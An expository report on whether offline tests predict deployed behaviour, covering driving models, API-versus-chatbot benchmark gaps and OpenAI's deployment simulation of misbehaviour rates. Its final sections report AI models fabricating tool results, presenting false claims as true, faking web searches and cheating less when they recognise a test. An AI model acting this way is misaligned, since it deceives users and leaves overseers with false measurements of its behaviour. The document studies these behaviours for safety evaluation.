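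The limit is very loose when a car can recover from mistakes, since drifting 20 centimetres and steering back does almost no harm. Ross and colleagues show that if an expert who took over after a mistake could keep the extra loss from it below u, the total extra loss would be at most uTε. If u is 3, the limit is 3 instead of 100. But ε is now the model's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert. Their training method, DAgger, collects data from those situations by letting the model drive and asking the expert for the right action at each point, then retrains the model on the answers.

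### Steering error and completed trips

The theorem does not settle how well open-loop error predicts driving in practice. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested this with 45 models in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The models controlled only the steering angle, while an expert program controlled the speed. After excluding the half of the models with the worst offline results, the researchers compared each remaining model's steering error on recorded drives with its success at completing trips in an unfamiliar town.

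They used the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line. The correlations should be negative, because lower error should go with more completed trips, so the table omits the minus signs.

| Recorded data | Error measure | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | Squared error | 0.54 |
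| Three cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Error relative to the expert's steering angle | 0.64 |
| Front camera | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

The correlation improved most when the test data included images from the two extra cameras. These pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled what a car would see after turning off course. Testing on them partly measures whether a model can recover, which the theory suggests is important. Codevilla and colleagues also added up errors over time, because a steady pull to one side is more dangerous than errors that cancel out, but this did not improve the correlation.

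Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first tended to turn at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and such brief mistakes barely affect an average over hours of driving.

The researchers also tried using offline error to choose between training options, such as different amounts of data. Choosing by squared error identified the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons, and choosing by the relative error measure did so in 10. Random choice would have been right about four or five times, so squared error helped little.

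The better measures did not all predict driving equally well on harder roads. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 models on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They scored driving by the share of the route completed, with penalties for collisions and other violations. The left-straight-right measure, the best of the front-camera measures in 2018, had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score, compared with 0.56 for the relative error measure.

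Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running each model several times with different units switched off at random and measuring how much its outputs varied. Weighting the errors this way raised the correlation to 0.69. Many of the 82 models were versions of the same network at different stages of training or with different numbers of units switched off, so they provide less independent evidence than 82 separate networks would. The real-world tests used small robot cars. On longer outdoor routes, an ordinary error measure predicted the driving score better than the new one.

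### Good copies and good drivers

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that planners that match human drivers' paths more closely sometimes drive worse in simulation. A planner decides the path a car should take once other software has located the road and nearby traffic. They used the nuPlan simulator, which draws on 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score reflects how closely a planner's path for the next eight seconds matches the human driver's. Its closed-loop score covers factors such as progress, comfort and collisions in a 15-second simulation. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

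| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors compounded until it left the road.

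Dauner and colleagues also made a hybrid that doubled PDM-Closed's open-loop score, from 42 to 84, by using a learned model to adjust the planned path beyond the first two seconds. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of the path to steer the car, so the car made the same movements and its closed-loop score stayed at 92.

The closed-loop scores have problems too. The other cars in the reactive simulation also follow IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. That advantage can't explain most of IDM's result, because IDM still scored 76 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. The human driver's recorded path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed. The replayed car could not respond when the simulated cars behaved differently from the real ones, so the score is a poor guide to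 whether PDM-Closed drives better than a person.

### Cheaper substitutes for a full simulation

A closed-loop simulation is slow because the simulator can't produce the next view until the car has moved. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, reduce the work by preparing the views in advance:

1. The planner receives a real recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation carries out the plan and scores it.
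2. The planner then plans another four seconds from each of about 12 artificial scenes. The researchers have already created these around the place where the human driver ended up.
3. The test averages the scores from the artificial scenes, giving more weight to those that start closest to where the planner's first plan ended.
4. It multiplies this average by the score from the first stage.

Suppose a planner scores 0.8 in the first stage, then 0.9 and 0.3 in two artificial scenes with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average for the second stage is 0.75, so the final score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A planner that does well from the human's position but cannot recover from a nearby one rightly loses points.

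Across 83 planners, the final score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. Computing the final score took 13 planner runs per scene instead of 80. Distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. Cao and colleagues chose some of their test's settings by comparing correlations on nuPlan, so 0.89 may be slightly too high. The planners also received the true positions of nearby objects, so the comparison did not test whether the artificial camera images were good enough.

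In a separate check of the artificial images, a planner that uses cameras scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions and 44.2 on artificial images from shifted positions. Most of the drop therefore came from starting away from the human driver's path rather than from the quality of the images.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight driving systems on two tests, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The first version of NAVSIM carries out a single four-second plan while other cars repeat their recorded movements. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as essentially open-loop, even though it scores collisions and progress. Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop test in CARLA. The systems' scores on the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.90.

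Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human driver's path and closed-loop results in seven systems, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. Neither correlation is strong enough to distinguish from chance in a sample this small.

Some parts of the NAVSIM score predicted closed-loop results better than others. Progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those results, against 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight systems scored at least 97.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, which left little variation to compare with closed-loop results. Progress may also matter more over a long route. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly, loses about 2% of its progress score in four seconds, then misses a green light and eventually runs out of time.

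They use the same reasoning to explain SafeDrive's results. SafeDrive had the best safety scores and came third on NAVSIM but only fifth on Bench2Drive, which they attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used scores slow driving separately.

The 0.90 correlation may not hold elsewhere. Aich and colleagues found that a NAVSIM-type score predicted driving less well in CARLA than it had in nuPlan. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo's researchers found that within a single family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a predictable curve as data and computing power increased, but the relationship did not hold between different designs. Open-loop tests may therefore be more useful to a company improving one design than to a customer comparing several suppliers.

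### From the simulator to the street

The studies above compare one test with another. Crash rates come from deployment, and they measure the safety part of quality in use, but not whether passengers arrive on time or enjoy the ride.

Waymo has the most useful crash data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. They read Waymo's crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

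Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is only about 64 Waymo crashes, so results for individual cities are less certain. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers', which the IIHS attributed to the small number of miles there, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%*, 2026).

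Teoh and colleagues counted Waymo crashes that people would reasonably have reported, but only those human crashes that someone did report. This probably makes human drivers look better than they are. But the two groups also drove in different conditions. 凤凰网 reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. These differences make the exact size of the reduction uncertain, but they probably don't account for a gap this large.

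By Waymo's own figures from September 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

No published study appears to link simulator scores to crash rates. Cao and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim their test predicts results on real roads. Waymo's record shows that its system as a whole has crashed less than human drivers, but not which earlier test would have predicted this. Finding that out would require scores and crash rates for several versions of the software, or for several companies' fleets.

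Crashes are so rare that small improvements in safety would be hard to confirm. If one version of Waymo's software had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, a version that was 10% safer would have about 58, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Developers could count more frequent events, such as hard braking, but would then have to show that those events predict crashes.

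## The same model tested through an API and through a chatbot

An exam question doesn't react to a model's answer the way traffic reacts to a car. A language model's test score should therefore predict the finished product's performance better than a steering error predicts a car's driving, at least if the questions stay the same. Researchers can check this by sending the same questions to a model through an API and through a chatbot.

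Researchers can test a company's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive the reply. They run most tests this way because they can send thousands of questions cheaply. They can also enter the questions on the company's website or app. Both methods give external metrics, but only the second tests the product that most people use.

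### Between the model and the reply

A chatbot is a model with other software around it. In the formula y = f(θ, x, c), the weights θ and the question x may be the same in the API and the chatbot, but c, everything else that affects a run, differs.

Part of c is the system prompt, instructions that the company places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with one, and updates to it do not apply to the API.

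Another part is routing, which decides which model answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a user who chose the fast "Instant" model might get the slower "Thinking" model for a hard question. A Plus subscriber who had sent 160 messages in three hours got a smaller model until the limit reset. ChatGPT still works somewhat like this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users get a different model from paying ones, and a user who reaches a limit on Thinking may continue with another model.

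Companies also choose sampling settings, which control how random a reply is. The best known is temperature. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1, it picks them at those rates. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the model picks the first answer about 94% of the time.

A chatbot may also remember earlier conversations, use tools such as web search, and filter what it shows. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, looked for signs of filtering by sending 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through their APIs and chatbot websites. A language model used as a judge classed 18% of the replies from each website as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API replies and 13% of GPT-5's. A separate classifier labelled 82% of website replies and 58% of API replies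 as moderated overall. Both methods found more moderation on the websites, but their rates differ so much that neither rate means much on its own. The results also don't show whether a filter, the system prompt or something else caused the difference between the websites and the APIs.

Companies can trace a problem to one of these layers more easily than outsiders can. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed complaints about its coding tool to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API. Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. It had also added an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic found no harm from this instruction in several weeks of internal tests, but it lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

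### Seven chatbots and nine benchmarks

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared API and chatbot replies from two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Between March and May 2026, they sent each question to each system five times through the API and five times through the chatbot, collecting about 102,000 replies.

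The researchers tried to remove every difference they could control. They used new accounts with memory turned off, and sent each question through both routes within seconds, in case a company updated its model. They turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search cannot be turned off, so they added a request not to use it. They removed formatting from the chatbots' replies and scored all the replies the same way. A manual check of 1,280 answers agreed with the automatic reading 98.7% of the time.

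The table gives the seven systems' average scores and the rank correlation between their API and chatbot scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chatbot | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
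| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert facts | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than chatbot scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. The interval is wide largely because the gap varies widely between benchmarks. Without AITA, the average gap would be about 2.3 points.

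AITA uses posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Each post has a second version, rewritten so that the poster is in the wrong. A model loses a point if it sides with the poster both times. This is an imperfect test of sycophancy, because a model that always said the poster was wrong would lose no points.

Scores through the API and in the chatbot differed by a statistically significant amount in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and the API score was higher in 40 of those. The largest gap was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AITA, where it scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chatbot. GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 94.0% to 75.0% on WinoGrande. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same both ways on ARC and TruthfulQA, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored about 3 points higher on HellaSwag in ChatGPT than through the API.

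The chatbots were also less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a system gets a question right in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, so its agreement on that question is 60%. Agreement averaged 96.9% through the APIs and 94.8% in the chatbots, a gap of 2.1 points. Most of this gap came from ChatGPT, whose two versions had gaps of 5.6 and 3.9 points. The gaps for the Claude and Gemini systems were between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

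The gap between GPT-5.4 Thinking's WinoGrande scores through the API and through ChatGPT had a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five runs, far more than chance would produce on 133 questions. Something probably changed between runs, such as the model behind ChatGPT or how long it reasoned. A lack of reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% through the API even with reasoning turned off.

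### Whether the better model stays better

The rank correlations average 0.52, so the systems' ranking through the APIs only partly matched their ranking as chatbots. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

The order changed most where the systems had nearly equal scores. On GSM8K, all seven API scores were between 97.9% and 99.1%, so a difference of a few questions could move a system several places. Some of this change in order would probably also occur between two batches of API runs. On AA-Omniscience, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, the order hardly changed.

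Averaging each system's nine scores also makes the ranking much more stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 between the API and chatbot results. An API test this broad would have been a good guide to which of these chatbots did best overall, but a poor guide to which did best at school maths.

Wang and colleagues misleadingly suggest that using the chatbot instead of the API can lower scores as much as downgrading by a full model version. They compare GPT-5.4 Thinking's average gap of 5.0 points between the API and the chatbot with an average difference of 4.5 points between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. But the 4.5-point figure ignores which model did better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks, and its average was 1.3 points lower.

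### Recreating the chatbot through the API

If researchers could make the API behave like the chatbot by changing its settings, they could keep testing through the API. Wang and colleagues first added publicly circulating system prompts, which they could do for five of the seven systems. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' 94.8%.

According to the paper's table of results, these five systems' accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbots, and adding the prompts reduced the difference to about half a point. But the prompts often moved individual scores further from the chatbot scores. GPT-5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, although it scored 91.3% in ChatGPT. On AITA, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 79.2% to 88.0%, although it scored 68.1% in the chatbot.

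In the table, the average absolute difference between API and chatbot scores is 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 points with them. The study's text gives 6.5 and 6.4 points, which don't match the table but lead to the same conclusion. A prompted API test might therefore estimate a chatbot's overall level fairly well but be unreliable for any particular ability.

The circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The official prompts don't fully solve this problem either, because Anthropic publishes only one version for its current models, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

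The researchers then varied the temperature and a related sampling setting for four models and found no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons, where it moved GPT-5.4's HellaSwag score by 2.2 points. These trials covered only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were already fairly small, so they don't show whether the same settings could explain the much larger gaps on AITA and WinoGrande.

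The study's main limitation is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly which model answers in each chatbot. Wang and colleagues matched each chatbot to the closest API model they could find in company documents. If a company used a smaller or slightly different model in its chatbot, some of the gap would come from the difference between models. The researchers could not test this or observe hidden routing. Three accounts per company gave similar BBQ scores, which makes large differences between accounts less likely.

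A model's name in the API does not reliably indicate how it will behave in a chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested two API models that OpenAI offered as equivalents of those in ChatGPT. Another language model played a suggestible user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and human graders scored the replies. GPT-4o reinforced the user's delusions nearly twice as strongly through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 did so about equally in both. The GPT-5 API model also changed while keeping the same name. Its ratio of harmful to helpful behaviour was about ten to one in August 2025 and had roughly reversed by October.

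### Chatbots that know their users

Wang, Baumann and colleagues turned off memory and used new accounts, so their results leave out personalization, the way a chatbot adapts to what it knows about a user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had examined personalization a year earlier in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to enter 13 prompts in their own accounts and paste the replies into a survey. They also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

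Nine prompts asked for recommendations. When asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla in 93% of API replies but 35% of the replies users received through the chatbot. Personalization is partly meant to produce this variety, since people like different companies.

Varied replies are harder to justify when a question has one correct answer. Two of the prompts were MMLU questions, and on one of them the chatbots' replies to users included all four options, some of which never appeared in the API replies. But the researchers chose these questions because the models' answers to them already varied, so we can't infer from this result how much accuracy falls in general. The chatbots also had system prompts and other software that the API lacked, so personalization may not explain all the extra variety. About half the people who started the survey dropped out, and those who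 finished may not be typical users.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo tested how a whole benchmark score might change by running 514 MMLU questions through the API for ten simulated users. Before each question, they gave the model either an unrelated past conversation or a short profile. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any ordinary run. For both models tested, scores varied between simulated users by amounts comparable to the 3.7 points separating first and fifth place on a public MMLU leaderboard, where the top two models were 0.6 points apart.

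### How much a few points matter

A gap of this size hardly affects a broad claim, such as that chatbots can do school maths, because every system in the 2026 comparison scored at least 93% on GSM8K through both the API and the chatbot. But it could change which model someone chooses if the two are only a point apart. Subtracting 3.4 points from every API score would not solve this, because the gap ranged from −3 to 28 points.

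Small gaps in accuracy also look larger as error rates. On GSM8K, the average error rate rose from 1.3% through the APIs to 3.0% in the chatbots. A tutoring service that answered a million such questions would give about 30,000 wrong answers, rather than the 13,000 expected from the API score.

These figures still come from exam-style prompts, and few people talk to a chatbot that way. Such prompts are also common in tests of medical chatbots. Companies can get closer to real use by replaying past conversations from their own products. Outside researchers have fewer options. OpenAI's terms prohibited automatically extracting data from ChatGPT, according to its help page on GPT-5.5, and Lipphardt and colleagues entered their prompts by hand after failing to automate this.

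## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour from replayed conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can test a new model on the many real conversations it has stored, instead of on exam questions. OpenAI has started doing this and calls the method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the released models did. The study is the most direct published test of whether measurements before release predict a language model's behaviour in live use by customers.

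### Replaying a conversation

Suppose a ChatGPT user asked GPT-5.2 to explain a tenancy agreement, read the reply, and then asked whether the landlord could keep the deposit. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers take these steps:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details.
2. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest. In the example, they keep GPT-5.2's explanation and the question about the deposit, but delete GPT-5.2's answer to that question.
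3. GPT-5.4 writes a new answer.
4. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
5. A grader, which is another language model with written instructions, checks each answer for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of answers that show a given kind is the forecast for it.
6. The researchers freeze the forecasts and the grader's instructions. After the release, they run the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

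The forecast is a rate, such as 12 per 100,000 replies, so the researchers can check its calibration as well as the direction of change it predicted.

Each replay ends after a single reply, so the method leaves out compounding error, the main problem with testing self-driving models on recorded data. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

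### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI disallows or considers unsafe, such as hate or encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

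Most of these behaviours are rare. In production, GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 replies for reasoning that it was being evaluated to 322 per 100,000 for presenting a claim as true when its own reasoning indicated it was false.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these prompts in launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the categories. The other assumed that each category's rate of misbehaviour would be the same as the previous model's.

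The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Which way the rates moved

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases that both methods covered, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. There were only 13 such cases, each consisting of one category at one release.

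| Cases | Number | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| The same, GPT-5.4 only | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The same, all releases, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Smaller changes | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Half of Challenging Prompts' wrong predictions were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change at any release, and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong each time. The production rate did change, so this is a weakness of the test, but it is a different problem from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Always predicting an increase would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases, one more than Challenging Prompts.

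For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. These changes matter less to a company deciding whether to release a model, and some of them may be noise.

Across all 20 categories, including those without a Challenging Prompts test, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of 1.5-fold or more.

### How close the rates were

The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. On this scale, the difference between 1 and 10 counts as much as the difference between 10 and 100.

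This figure is less impressive than it looks because the categories have very different base rates. Replies that present false facts as true are always far more common than replies that praise extremists, and a forecaster who knew only these differences could achieve a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

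Comparing the forecast changes from GPT-5.2's rates with the actual changes is more revealing. Their correlation on the same scale is about 0.39, or about 0.73 without calculator hacking, the category with the largest error. So the simulation contained information about what would change, but one bad forecast among 20 could hide much of it.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in eight of the 11 content categories, and underestimates are the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether a model is safe to release. For harassment, for example, the forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 63.4.

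Williams and colleagues had also registered a formal test. If q is the observed rate and p the forecast, the forecast's loss is

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. They expected the simulation to have a lower average loss than the forecast of no change. It had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test did not support their hypothesis (p = 0.66).

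Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation did best on lying about tools, which rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, close to the forecast of 198. For fabricated facts, it forecast a fall from 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322. The gain from the first forecast and the loss from the second nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The result also changed during the analysis. The researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the forecast of no change look much worse than it was. With that error, the simulation had the lower average loss, but the difference was not significant. They also fixed an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. After the correction, the simulation still had a lower loss in six of the nine comparable categories, with a p-value of 0.047 for the average.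 Because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat that result as confirmation.

OpenAI emphasises that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In those categories, a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor. In the other nine categories, the simulation was more accurate in only three. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

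A developer can pick out large changes only by the size of the forecast change. In eight categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of them the actual rate moved in the forecast direction. The study's direction test did better partly because it compares two simulated rates, so any bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. Developers who use the method would probably benefit from making the same comparison.

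### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI's models started doing this with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

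Williams and colleagues traced such errors to their sources by running an extra simulation after the release. Let A be GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's old conversations, which is the forecast. Let B be its simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and C its actual rate. Then

C/A = (C/B) × (B/A).

B and C use the same model and the same source of conversations, so C/B shows how far the test environment differed from the real product. A and B use the same environment, so B/A shows the effect of changes in what users wrote and in the earlier replies. If A is 10, B is 12 and C is 36, the environment contributes a factor of 3 and the changed conversations a factor of 1.2, for a total of 3.6. The two errors can also partly cancel.

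For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. In the formula y = f(θ, x, c), they had the right weights and realistic inputs, but the wrong c. The same kind of difference could explain why chatbots and APIs gave different scores on the same questions.

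This is fairly encouraging for the method, because engineers can correct test software more easily than they can predict users' habits. They can also check for environmental errors before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the result with its known rates. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product, so changed conversations, which had a small effect here, may have a larger one in a bigger release.

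In a typical category, the rates varied more during one model's time in production than between that model and the next. Changes in users' habits may not fully explain this, because OpenAI was also changing system prompts during these periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, although they sampled from a longer period themselves.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit can discover new problems. In a retrospective simulation of GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found the behaviour even though nobody had listed it beforehand. But it was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases, so this was an easy test.

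### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of the tasks it takes to be real and 5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every test, the developers will measure a cheating rate of 5%, but the rate among users will be 30%. A larger test would make the 5% estimate more precise without correcting this error.

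Real conversations should contain fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

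All three rates for the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. The detector, for example, labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests.

The detector was another copy of GPT-5.2. The researchers showed it finished transcripts and asked directly whether each one was a test. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its near-perfect score shows that ordinary tests are easy to recognise when someone asks, but not that the model was considering whether it was being tested while it worked. Many of the production conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

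Evaluation awareness does not make a forecast less accurate if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this "evaluation invariance" and criticises Anthropic for publishing little about whether Claude Mythos 5.2 has it. According to cheema, Anthropic judged in its own audit that Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and that this influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, but did not estimate how the model's behaviour changed.

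A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

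Newer models also seem to consider more often whether they are being tested. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure comes from a test rather than ordinary use, and it doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief. The newsletter Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this limited what its tests of Astra could show.

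Replayed conversations become more useful as models get better at spotting artificial tests. But the evidence that these conversations look real to a model comes from GPT-5.2, and a more perceptive model might notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed, such as the fact that another model wrote the earlier replies.

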